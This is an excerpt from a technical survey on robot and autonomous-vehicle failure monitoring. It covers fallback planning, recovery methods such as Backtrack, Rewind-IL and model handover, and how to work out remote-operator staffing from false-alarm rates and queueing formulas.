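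The collection draws on news reports and public hearings, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) couldn't have supplied a rate either. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes immobilised vehicles as common but says the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. In a 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority reported unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours. It believed that emergency calls captured only a fraction of them, because most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around.

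Even a low rate of badly placed stops would matter at the present scale. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. If one in 10,000 of those trips ended in a badly placed stop, there would be at least 100 such stops a month.

California changed its rules in April 2026 to require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization". This means that a driverless vehicle has stopped in an active traffic lane and can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes the stop lasted, the road's speed limit, whether the vehicle blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks, and whether any of their other vehicles were immobilised at the same time.

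These reports should eventually provide a count, but the definition leaves out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself. It may also leave out many of the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, because they later finished their trips.

Sudden braking is a related hazard. The same paper cites research finding that 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show who was at fault, and human drivers also rear-end each other. But federal regulators did investigate the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. California now requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the vehicle decelerates at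 more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s.

Moving a stopped car out of the way can be more dangerous than leaving it in place. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

### Keeping a way out open

A robot that starts looking for a safe place to stop only when the flag comes may find that it can no longer reach one. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, proposed planning for this before anything goes wrong. MPC, or model predictive control, is a method in which a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

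1. At every step, the computer makes a normal plan for the task, using position estimates from a neural network that interprets camera images.
2. It also makes a fallback plan that relies only on sensors that would still work if the network failed. This plan must end in a "recovery set", a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the network. For a delivery drone, the set might be every landed position that isn't on a road.
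3. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the robot then carries out.
4. If a flag comes at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, it makes two new plans.

The fallback therefore affects how the robot moves even when no failure is flagged. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side until it found a plan that could land it on the far side, and then crossed. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the vision system failed, the drone came down on the road.

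Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone also simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and bad weather made its estimates useless. When a monitor raised a flag, the aircraft braked. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With the accepted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented a real failure.

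Unlike the recipe that uses only successful episodes, the calibration bounds missed failures instead of false alarms. It needs examples of the vision network failing, at least 20 for a 5% bound.

With this method, the robot moves somewhat slower to keep its fallback within reach. It also can't return to normal operation after a flag, so a false alarm ends the run.

### The delay between flag and decision

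A monitor can often detect that something is unusual long before the robot can work out how to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, AESOP, that does the two jobs separately. AESOP first compares what the robot sees with records of normal operation, which takes about a twentieth of a second. If the scene is unusual, it uses a large language model to choose whether to carry on or head for one of several recovery areas.

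The robot keeps moving while the model runs, so an area that was within reach when the flag was raised may be out of reach by the time the model responds. AESOP's planner assumes a maximum waiting time and keeps all the recovery plans identical for that long, so the robot can still reach whichever area the model picks. In practice, a drone slows down and descends while it waits. If the model classifies the scene as harmless, the drone resumes its task, so a false alarm delays the run briefly instead of ending it. In a test on a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered a flag, and the model correctly let the landing continue.

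In 500 simulated scenarios, a planner that looked for a route only after detecting danger reached the chosen area 15% of the time. One that kept a fallback available but ignored the model's delay reached it 23% of the time. AESOP, which planned for the delay, reached it every time.

The 100% is how often the drone reached the area the model chose, whether or not the choice was a good one. In a separate test on written scene descriptions, the most accurate model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones.

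The result also depends on an assumed maximum delay of 1.5 seconds, and the guarantee no longer applies if the model's answer takes longer than the assumed maximum. On the real drone's computer, queries to the model used in the flight tests took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel under 4 metres in 1.5 seconds but 47 metres in 18.9. Its planner planned only 4 seconds ahead, so it could not have covered an 18.9-second wait.

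Newer language models have not removed the problem. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests a language model as the planner for a simulated rover, and the median call took 16.1 seconds. The researchers stopped the mission clock during each call so that computing speed would not affect the results. *REINS* (2026), on automated driving, also pauses simulated time while the model responds. These tests measure whether a decision is good, but not whether it would have come in time.

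One alternative is to do the slow reasoning in advance. The system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses large models to identify fallback goals and dangerous areas before a flag comes, so that an ordinary motion planner can then respond quickly. For driving, *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) states that plans made ahead help only if they stay valid for longer than the model takes to produce them. For real vehicles, *REINS* proposes acting on a simple fallback within a few milliseconds while the model works in the background for about 1.6 seconds, so the model's answer comes too late for the situation that prompted it and helps only in later ones.

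### Output lost to false stops

A stop that endangers nobody still costs production. Suppose a robot's work cycle takes L seconds, a share q of cycles contains a false stop, and each stop lasts h seconds until the robot is running again, including any wait for an operator. The average cycle then takes L + q × h seconds, and the share of output lost is

q × h / (L + q × h).

If a robot's cycle takes 60 seconds, false stops occur in 5% of cycles and each restart takes 120 seconds, the average cycle takes 66 seconds. The robot loses 9.1% of its output, completing 54.5 cycles an hour instead of 60. This assumes it resumes where it left off. If it has to start the cycle again and the stops come halfway through on average, each stop wastes another 30 seconds and the loss rises to 11.1%.

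If a robot rarely fails, q is close to the false-alarm rate f. Keeping the loss below 1% in this example would require an f of about 0.5%. Conformal calibration needs at least 199 successful episodes to set a finite threshold for that target.

The loss depends only on the product of q and h, so halving the restart time helps as much as halving the number of false stops, and it may be easier. If the robot could restart in 10 seconds, false stops in 5% of cycles would reduce output by only 0.8%. This is a good reason to use a category 2 stop for failure flags where it is safe, since it keeps the motors powered and the arm on its path.

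Losses grow quickly when robots depend on one another. If ten linked stations each stop independently in 2% of cycles, all ten run without stopping in only 82% of cycles (0.98¹⁰). With the same cycle and restart times as before, one such station working alone would lose 3.8% of its output. The line would lose about 27% if any stop halts all ten stations and those that stop in the same cycle restart together.

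Storage space between stations reduces the loss, because the other stations can keep working on stored parts while one restarts. With unlimited storage, the line's loss would fall towards the 3.8% that a single station loses. Real lines have limited storage, so their loss is between that figure and the loss with no storage.

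## How often does automatic recovery work?

A robot that recovers from a failure by itself doesn't have to wait for someone to restart it. Some policies do this without a monitor. For example, if the gripper misses a pen, the next camera images show an empty gripper, and the policy reaches again. A recovery routine is therefore worth adding only if it rescues episodes in which the policy alone would have failed.

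In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured unaided recovery on a cheap open-source arm whose imprecise joints and motors make mistakes common. They trained four policies on 100 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, including packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder, and ran each policy 20 times per task. They counted a recovery when the policy got back to a workable state after a mistake and carried on without help.

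| Policy | Successes in 80 trials | Chances to recover | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 8 | 21% |
| ACT | 27 | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 31 | 1 | 3% |

These samples are small, so with 8 recoveries from 26 chances, the true rate for π0.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%. The rate also depends heavily on the task. π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 chances when packing snacks, but all four policies combined recovered in only 1 of 39 when sorting blocks by colour.

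More than 90% of each policy's failed trials included a repetition loop, in which the arm makes much the same movements over and over without making progress. Extra time does little for a robot stuck in such a loop. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, doubling the time limit raised the success of three policies by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points on LIBERO-Long, the group of long multi-step tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

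### Retracing recent movements

The recovery method in that paper, Backtrack, moves the arm back along the path it has just taken, in the hope that the policy will do better from an earlier position. It works as follows:

1. A small network reads the policy's internal activations and estimates the chance that the episode will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold (between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy), the controller pauses the policy.
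2. The arm retraces its path. It either goes back a fixed 50 steps or continues until the estimate drops below a second, lower threshold, within a minimum and maximum distance.
3. The unchanged policy takes over again from wherever the arm has stopped.
4. During a cooldown of 50 steps, the monitor can't trigger another retreat. Without this pause, it might fire again on the state the arm has only just left.
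5. After three retreats, the policy runs unassisted until the episode ends.

The controller reverses the movements the arm made, which can differ from the ones the policy commanded. For example, if the table blocked a downward push, reversing the command would raise the arm even though it had not moved down.

| Policy on LIBERO-Long | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Net reduction in failures |
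|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

All of these runs had the doubled time limit, so the gains are in addition to any from extra time. But extra time helped π0.5 more than the retreats did. Its gain from retreats fell from 1.6 points to 0.7 on the test runs not used to choose the settings.

Backtrack can help even when it has many false alarms. With π0-FAST, it triggered in 33.7% of episodes, although the policy alone fails in only 14.7%. More than half of the flagged episodes would therefore have succeeded anyway, and at least 22% of the episodes that would have succeeded were flagged. Success still rose by 7.1 points, presumably because going back a short way and trying again rarely ruins an episode.

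That tolerance depends on the length of the retreat. With retreats of 25 to 100 steps, π0-FAST gained 7.1 points. With the same trigger threshold but retreats of 50 to 150 steps and a lower threshold for stopping them, it gained only 0.8. For π0.5, with a trigger threshold of 0.90, retreats of 50 to 150 steps reduced success by 1.9 points, while fixed 50-step retreats raised it by 0.8. Longer retreats may do worse partly because they take more time. Three retreats of 150 steps use 450 of the 1,040 steps allowed, and the robot then has to repeat the work it has undone.

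Automatic recovery can barely raise success rates on easy tasks. In the LIBERO group that tests handling different objects, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time without recovery. If recovery turned 1% of those successes into failures, it would do more harm than rescuing all the original failures could offset. With Backtrack, the measured success rate rose by 0.16 points in that group, while π0-FAST's fell by 0.2 and 0.4 points on two of the easier groups.

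Backtrack approximately restores the arm's position but doesn't restore the scene. A cup that the arm has knocked over stays knocked over, and the arm may hit it again on the way back. On MetaWorld, a second set of simulated tasks, physically retracing the path raised success by 2.8 points. Success rose by 5.7 points when the simulator instantly returned the arm to its earlier state, which a physical robot can't do. The instant return is more precise and takes no time, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

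### Returning to a checkpoint

A robot can return to a point where the task was known to be going well, instead of going back a set distance. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) chooses such points in advance. A vision-language model picks out moments in the training demonstrations when a stage is clearly complete, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. The policy's image encoder turns each moment into a list of numbers, a checkpoint that the system can compare with later camera images.

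The system tracks how closely the current scene resembles each checkpoint. When the resemblance to one of them has not risen above its peak for 30 steps, the system treats that checkpoint as just passed and stores the arm positions from the peak. A monitor called TIDE measures how much the newest action chunk contradicts the plan made one step earlier. If TIDE raises a flag, the arms move straight back to the stored positions. The system then clears the policy's remaining planned actions and restarts the policy.

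Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, including folding a towel and putting a hammer in a drawer. They ran 20 trials of each task under normal conditions and another 20 in which an operator deliberately caused a failure, for example by nudging an object or reopening a drawer. They also replaced the detector and the return point, one at a time, to find out which part of the system mattered most.

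| Detector | Where the arms return to | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no return) | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE | last checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect | last checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| TIDE | wherever the warning score drops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The return point mattered far more than the detector. FAIL-Detect, an older detector, raised false alarms in about a third of successful episodes, compared with 2% for TIDE. Returning the robot to a checkpoint when FAIL-Detect raised a flag still produced most of the benefit. Pairing TIDE with a poor return point produced almost none, because the warning score can drop while the arms are still on the path that led to the failure. The policy then repeats the same mistake.

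Backtrack also sometimes stops when a score falls, and that version still helped two of its three policies. But it uses a different score and always goes back at least 25 or 50 steps, which may be enough to get the arm off the bad path.

Without disturbances, the gain was 16 extra successes in 120 trials. If the trials are independent, the true improvement is probably between 2 and 24 percentage points. The gain with disturbances is much too large to be luck, but the operator was causing failures that a new attempt could fix. That gain therefore measures how well the robot handles failures of that kind, which may be rare in ordinary use.

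The method assumes that the arms have a clear path back to the checkpoint and that the policy can do the task from a clean start. Zheng and colleagues left out simulated tasks that the policy had never learned, such as serving a coffee mug, where it succeeded 6% of the time. The system also doesn't check the scene before sending the arms back, so if a wrench has fallen out of reach, the arms return to their old positions but the wrench remains out of reach. Towels were the hardest case. TIDE caught only half of the towel failures, because the policy's plans for cloth are inconsistent even when nothing is going wrong, and success in undisturbed trials rose by only one trial in 20.

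### Recovering at the right moment

Some policies first generate an image of how the scene should look a little later, then compute actions to reach it. If something in the scene has gone wrong, the generated image may be wrong too. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the policy generate 12 such images before it starts, while the scene is still in order. After a failure, a small network picks one of them to stay fixed as the policy's target. The arm doesn't have to retrace its path, and the chosen image may show a stage before or after the one the robot had reached.

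In simulated tasks that Shin and colleagues ran with one injected failure per episode, automatic recovery raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% if it started exactly when the failure occurred. When the system had to detect the failure from the arm's own movements, success reached only 64.4%, so imperfect timing removed more than half of the benefit. On ordinary tasks with no injected failures, recovery with this detector raised success slightly, from 91.3% to 92.0%, so any disruptions did not outweigh the rescues. The tests excluded failures that no recovery could fix, such as an object leaving the workspace or breaking, so the rescue rate among all failures would be lower.

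*PREFAIL* (2026) covers a factory job in which a robot lifts parts on a carrier that holds them only by friction. Moving faster shortens the work cycle but can make a part slip. The system predicts slips from how the part moves relative to the carrier. For each recorded movement, the dataset includes a predetermined recoverability horizon, the latest moment at which intervening could still prevent the failure. A test can therefore check whether a flag left enough time to act.

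### Switching to a stronger policy

After retracing or rewinding, the robot resumes the task with the same policy that was having difficulty. A better policy, if available, can take over instead. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) runs SmolVLA on the robot and π0.5, which is too large for the robot's computer, on a server. One server can control only about two robots full-time, so the aim is to use the server as little as possible.

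The monitor is FIPER. On a flag, the arm opens its gripper, rises to its starting height and returns to its starting position, which takes up to 80 steps. The large model then controls the robot until the episode ends, and the robot sends the server one request for every 10 steps. In the symbols used earlier, the average number of requests per episode is approximately

[p × d + (1 − p) × f] × (average steps left after the flag and the arm reset) / 10.

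The bracketed term is the share of episodes that the robot hands over, including false alarms. In the LIBERO object-handling tasks, the small model failed in 16.2% of episodes. The monitor flagged 76 of those 81 failures (d = 94%) and 28 of the 419 successes (f = 6.7%), so the robot handed over 20.8% of episodes. Each handed-over episode took about 16 requests. Averaged over all episodes, that is 3.4 requests per episode, compared with 15.0 when using the large model all the time.

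| LIBERO tasks | Small model alone | With handover | Large model alone | Requests saved, compared with large model alone | Share of requests used by failed handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.8% | 94.4% | 96.8% | 77% | 32% |
| Goal | 76.3% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 60% | 44% |
| Spatial | 67.3% | 89.7% | 94.0% | 49% | 39% |
| Long | 35.0% | 63.6% | 93.2% | 34% | 63% |

On the three groups of shorter tasks, handing over from the small model to the large one succeeded almost as often as using the large model from the start. On the long tasks, handover's success rate was 30 percentage points lower, and the large model completed only 49% of the episodes it took over. The large model can do these tasks when it starts them itself, so the extra failures must occur because the small model has already disturbed the scene and less time remains.

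A failed handover uses more requests than a successful one because the large model keeps trying until the time limit. On the long tasks, failed handovers took 33 requests on average and successful ones took 21. If the robot skipped every handover that was going to fail, the average would drop from 19.2 requests per episode to 7.1 with no loss of success. Nishio calculated this from recorded episodes, but a working robot would have to predict which handovers would fail.

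At the normal threshold, all 28 wrongly flagged object-handling episodes still succeeded after the handover. At a much looser threshold, the robot handed over 382 episodes that the small model would have completed, and 75 of them failed. Overall success fell to 82.8%, slightly worse than with the small model alone, and the robot sent more requests than if the large model had been in control throughout. The arm reset probably explains part of the loss, because it takes time and makes the robot let go of whatever it is holding. But without the reset, success with handover was 5 to 15 points lower across the four groups.

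The benefit of handover also depends on a generous time limit. The object-handling tests allowed 500 steps, and successful episodes with a handover took a median of 306. Under LIBERO's normal limit of 280 steps, handover succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the small model alone.

A timer was again hard to beat on some tasks. On the long tasks, handing over every unfinished episode at a fixed step did as well as the monitor, with 64.2% success. On the object-handling tasks, a handover at step 200 reached 93.6% with almost the same number of requests. The monitor was clearly better on the other two groups, by 4 and 9 points.

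Chen tested AEGIS with the same pair of models but switched back and forth within an episode. The small model failed 646 of 700 episodes on LIBERO's spatial tasks, and switching to the large model when the monitor raised a flag rescued 10.1% of those failures. Two control experiments used the large model for a similar share of the time. Switching at times chosen without the monitor rescued 4.6%, and switching at random rescued 5.1%. Timing the switches by the monitor's flags therefore roughly doubled the number of rescues, from about 30 to 65.

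On the same group of tasks, Nishio's handovers removed about two thirds of failures with the arm reset and about 40% without it. Part of the difference may come from leaving the large model in control after it takes over. Nishio's small model also failed only a third of the time, so its failures may have been easier to recover from.

AEGIS has two safeguards against doing harm. It never switches during the first fifth of an episode, partly because the language-model critic's early interventions ruined tasks that were going well. It also limits how many times the monitor can trigger. The rescue rate can't show how well these safeguards work, because it counts only episodes that the small model would have failed. There were also few successes to disrupt, only 54 in 700 episodes.

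### Corrections matched to the mistake

The methods so far respond in the same way whatever has gone wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor to predict the type of failure as well, choosing from ten categories such as a failed grasp or the wrong destination. After a flag in simulation, the robot pauses and applies one of three corrections:

- If the monitor predicts a wrong destination or a bad placement, the gripper moves a little towards the correct destination.
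- If it predicts a failed grasp, the gripper moves sideways, at right angles to its recent motion.
- For any other type, the policy plans again from where it is.

In one demonstration, a simulated robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong half of a dish drainer. The monitor raised a flag, the correction moved the gripper to the other half, and the policy finished the job. On a real arm, pointing the wrist camera at a toy mushroom turned a missed grasp into a successful one. These are selected examples, and Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often the corrections rescue or spoil an episode, so there is no rescue rate to compare with the other methods.

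The monitor often predicts the wrong type of failure on unfamiliar tasks. In simulation, its top prediction was right 20% to 26% of the time, averaged over the types of failure, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real arm, it was right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing among the five types used in that test. On familiar tasks with a real arm, it was right 54% of the time. A wrong prediction can still lead to the right correction, since there are only three corrections, but it can also cause the gripper to move away from an object it was about to grasp. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest considering the three most likely types and preparing for the riskiest.

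A targeted correction also has to come before the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore used a method called Learn-then-Test, which sets a target for failures flagged in time and a limit on false alarms. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration episodes give strong statistical evidence that the threshold meets both requirements, and it returns none if no threshold passes. The simulated tests used roughly 160 to 210 calibration episodes, including failed ones.

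In one set of 14 runs, the targets were at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures flagged in time. The method found an acceptable threshold in seven runs. On familiar tasks, both targets were met in all seven. On unfamiliar tasks, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the false-alarm target was met in five of the seven and the detection target in four. On average, the seven monitors flagged 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 37% on unfamiliar ones. A correction that must come before the mistake could have prevented at most those percentages of failures.

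CheckVLA, a system by Liu and colleagues, rewrites the rest of an action chunk without having to classify the failure, and it allows for the time the rewrite takes. It disrupted few healthy episodes in their tests, perhaps because a rewrite changes the robot's movements less than a retreat or a reset does.

### Why retries need a limit

Each failed retry makes it less likely that the next one will work. Suppose that half of flagged episodes are hopeless and that the other half have a 60% chance of rescue on each retry. The first retry rescues 30% of flagged episodes. If it fails, the episode is more likely to be hopeless, so the second retry has only a 17% chance of working. The third has an 8% chance and the fourth less than 4%. Three retries rescue 47% of the episodes, and unlimited retries would rescue at most 50%.

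Backtrack's results fit this pattern. With π0.5, the success rate was 94.1% with no retreats and between 95.7% and 96.3% with limits of one to five retreats per episode. The first retreat may have produced most of the improvement, although the test was too small to rule out differences of a few points between the limits.

Rewind-IL sets no limit on the number of recoveries, and Zheng and colleagues report an average of 1.26 per successful episode. That average leaves out failed episodes, where a robot would be most likely to rewind repeatedly. Experiments end such loops with a time limit, which a robot in a warehouse may not have.

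A robot needs a limit on the total time it spends recovering as well as on the number of attempts, because even a few attempts can take a long time. AEGIS allows its monitor to trigger on no more than about 5% of an episode's steps, but each trigger keeps the large model running for at least 30 steps, so the large model was active on 38% of steps. The robot also needs something else to do when it reaches either limit, such as a safe stop or a call to a human.

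Retries can also do damage, and the risk grows with each one. If each retry has a 2% chance of knocking something over, the chance of this happening at least once is about 6% over three retries and 33% over 20. The success rates in these experiments wouldn't reflect this damage, because a robot that breaks a plate on its first retry and completes the task on its second still counts as a success.

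Each kind of recovery has its own hazards. Nishio's arm reset opens the gripper wherever the arm is, so the robot drops whatever it is holding. This does little harm to a simulated block but could break a real glass. Backtrack reverses the gripper's movements along with the arm's, so it tends to release an object near where it picked it up, but it can run the arm into objects that have moved in the meantime. Rewind-IL's straight return is riskier in a crowded workspace, where Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the original path or using a motion planner that avoids obstacles.

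Retracing is safe only if the path is still clear. When a robot drops something, a person nearby may well reach in to pick it up, putting their hand where the arm is about to return. The backward movement is also harder to anticipate than the task, because it isn't part of the normal job. The sensors that trigger the robot's protective stop therefore have to cover the return path too, and a protective stop has to override any recovery in progress.

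## How much human work do flags create?

When a robot runs out of retries or has no automatic recovery that fits the problem, it has to hand the episode to a person. Each handoff may take only a couple of minutes, but a fleet can produce hundreds an hour, and many will be for episodes that needed no help.

### From episodes to operators

Suppose that every flag leads to a request for human help, and that no episode has more than one flag. With p, d and f defined as before,

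requests per robot-hour = episodes per hour × [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

Multiplying the requests per robot per hour by the number of robots gives the fleet's requests per hour. Multiplying that by the handling time per request, in hours, gives the average number of operators busy handling requests.

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, each attempts 30 episodes an hour, with p = 5%, d = 90% and f = 5%. An operator needs two minutes to handle each request.

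1. The monitor flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of episodes.
2. Each robot makes 30 × 0.0925 = 2.775 requests an hour, or about one every 22 minutes.
3. The fleet makes 277.5 requests an hour.
4. At two minutes each, those requests take 9.25 hours of work every hour, which keeps 9.25 operators busy.

False alarms make up 51% of the requests, so 4.75 of those operators spend their time on robots that would have succeeded anyway. If f fell to 1%, the fleet would make 163.5 requests an hour and need 5.45 operators. Even with no false alarms, real failures would keep 4.5 operators busy.

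A better policy reduces the workload by less than it reduces failures, because the monitor still raises false alarms. If the robots failed in 1% of episodes instead of 5%, and the monitor stayed the same, failures would fall by 80% but the workload only by 37%, to 5.85 operators. About 85% of the requests would then be false alarms. Automatic recovery reduces the workload in proportion to the requests it prevents. If it resolved 60% of the flagged episodes in the original example, the remaining requests would take 3.7 operators.

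### The queue for an operator

Ten operators are enough for 9.25 operators' work only if the requests arrive evenly, and they don't. Several robots will sometimes ask within the same few seconds, and at other times nobody will ask for a minute. The standard tool for this problem is the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone traffic. With a workload of a operators and a staff of c operators, the chance that a request has to wait is

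C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The average wait is C × h / (c − a), where h is the handling time and requests that an operator answers at once count as zero. With ten operators and a = 9.25, C is 74.5%, so the average wait is 0.745 × 120 / 0.75, or 119 seconds.

| False-alarm rate | Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
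| 5% | 10 | 74% | 119 seconds |
| 5% | 11 | 49% | 33 seconds |
| 5% | 12 | 31% | 13 seconds |
| 1% | 6 | 76% | 166 seconds |
| 1% | 7 | 44% | 34 seconds |
| 1% | 8 | 24% | 11 seconds |

Two extra operators cut the average wait by almost 90%, but staff are then idle 23% of the time. Robots can't get quick answers unless operators are idle some of the time. Cutting f from 5% to 1% lets eight operators give slightly faster service than twelve did at 5%.

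Staffing seats day and night takes several times as many employees as are on duty at once. Twelve seats need 2,016 hours of work a week, or 54 people working 37.5 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Eight seats would need 36 people.

Erlang C assumes that requests keep coming at the same average rate however long the queue gets, but a robot that has stopped to wait for help raises no new flags. A version of the formula for a fixed number of robots allows for this, and with ten operators it gives an average wait of about 23 seconds instead of two minutes. Part of the reason is that the robots are doing less work, which waiting times alone don't show. At any moment, about ten of the 100 robots are standing still, most of them with an operator already helping, so the fleet makes about 250 requests an hour instead of 278.

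The same version of the formula shows why operators should share one queue. If each of the ten operators looked after a separate group of ten robots, the average wait would rise from 23 seconds to just over three minutes, because some operators would sit idle while others had robots waiting.

Both versions also assume that robots request help independently of one another. This assumption matters far more than fleet size, as the last part of this section explains.

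### How many robots can one person serve?

Researchers on human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), derive it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person needs to get it going again. Then

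fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort.

In the example, a robot runs for 21.6 minutes between flags and then needs two minutes of help, so the fan-out is 23.6 / 2, or about 12 robots per operator. With f at 1%, it is about 19. These are upper limits because they assume that the operator is never idle and that robots never wait for help.

A high fan-out isn't necessarily good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the robots in the example worked at half speed, one person could serve about 23 of them, but each would complete only about half as many episodes.

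Measured values also tend to be too optimistic. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching for targets. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot made progress after a command before it stalled or received another.

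They also divided interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing which one to help, working out what that robot was doing, deciding what to do about it, and giving the command. They found that giving the command took up little of this time when one person ran several robots. They expected the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grew, so a handling time measured with one robot will probably be too short for a fleet.

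A monitor that raises flags spares the operator much of the checking, but the operator still has to work out what has happened in an unfamiliar scene. If that added 30 seconds to the two-minute estimate, the workload in the example would rise from 9.25 operators to 11.6, which is too much for ten people.

### What companies disclose about their fleets

The most detailed public staffing figures are for driverless vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The vehicles drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer questions the cars send but don't watch the cars continuously or drive them.

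Waymo has one agent on duty for about every 43 vehicles. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 agent-hours a week, or one agent-hour for about every 34 rides and 340 miles. Waymo therefore pays for about 106 seconds of agent time per ride.

We can't tell from these ratios how often the cars request help. If each request took ten seconds and the agents were never idle, 106 seconds per ride would be enough for about ten requests on every ride. If each request took two minutes and the agents were busy only a tenth of the time, they would handle about one request every eleven rides, a rate about 120 times lower. The vehicle ratio is also hard to compare with other fleets, because the 3,000 cars include some that are charging or parked at any moment.

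In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles called for remote help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the figure confidential and potentially misleading, since companies don't measure it in a standard way. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey said none of the seven had disclosed the figure.

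According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", and the average time from a car's request to the agent's answer, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Some requests may therefore need very little human work, but the letter doesn't give the time agents spend on requests that the cars resolve first.

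The agents return to a shared pool after each request, which keeps queues short for the reason given above. The pool isn't completely shared, because agents may answer only the request types they are certified for, and a team based in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo forecasts demand by city and time of day to decide how many people it needs. It reports that requests per mile have fallen substantially, but withholds the rates.

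Motional's letter contains one of the few figures on what the requests are about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to 6%. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop is consistent with less human work, but a share doesn't show how often interactions happened. If interactions about everything else had stayed level, the total would have fallen by about 89%. If they had increased enough, the total could have risen.

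An older estimate shows that a proxy for the request rate can be misleading. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports Goodall's calculation of how many remote operators would be needed for all driving in the United States.

Goodall assumed that each request takes five minutes and that a vehicle makes one every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated system in California in 2018. On those assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the country, with one busy operator for about 4,800 vehicles on the road. Waymo actually has about a hundred times as many operators per vehicle. Part of the gap is spare capacity, but the 2018 figure also counts disengagements rather than requests for advice, which Waymo's cars now make even in some situations where they could proceed confidently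 without it.

### When many robots ask at once

Robots in a fleet usually run the same policy and monitor, so one change in their surroundings can affect all of them. Suppose a power flicker makes all 100 robots in the example raise a flag at the same moment. Ten operators taking two minutes per request need 20 minutes to clear the queue, and the average wait is nine minutes. Adding two operators reduces that average only to 7.4 minutes, although it cuts ordinary waits by almost 90%.

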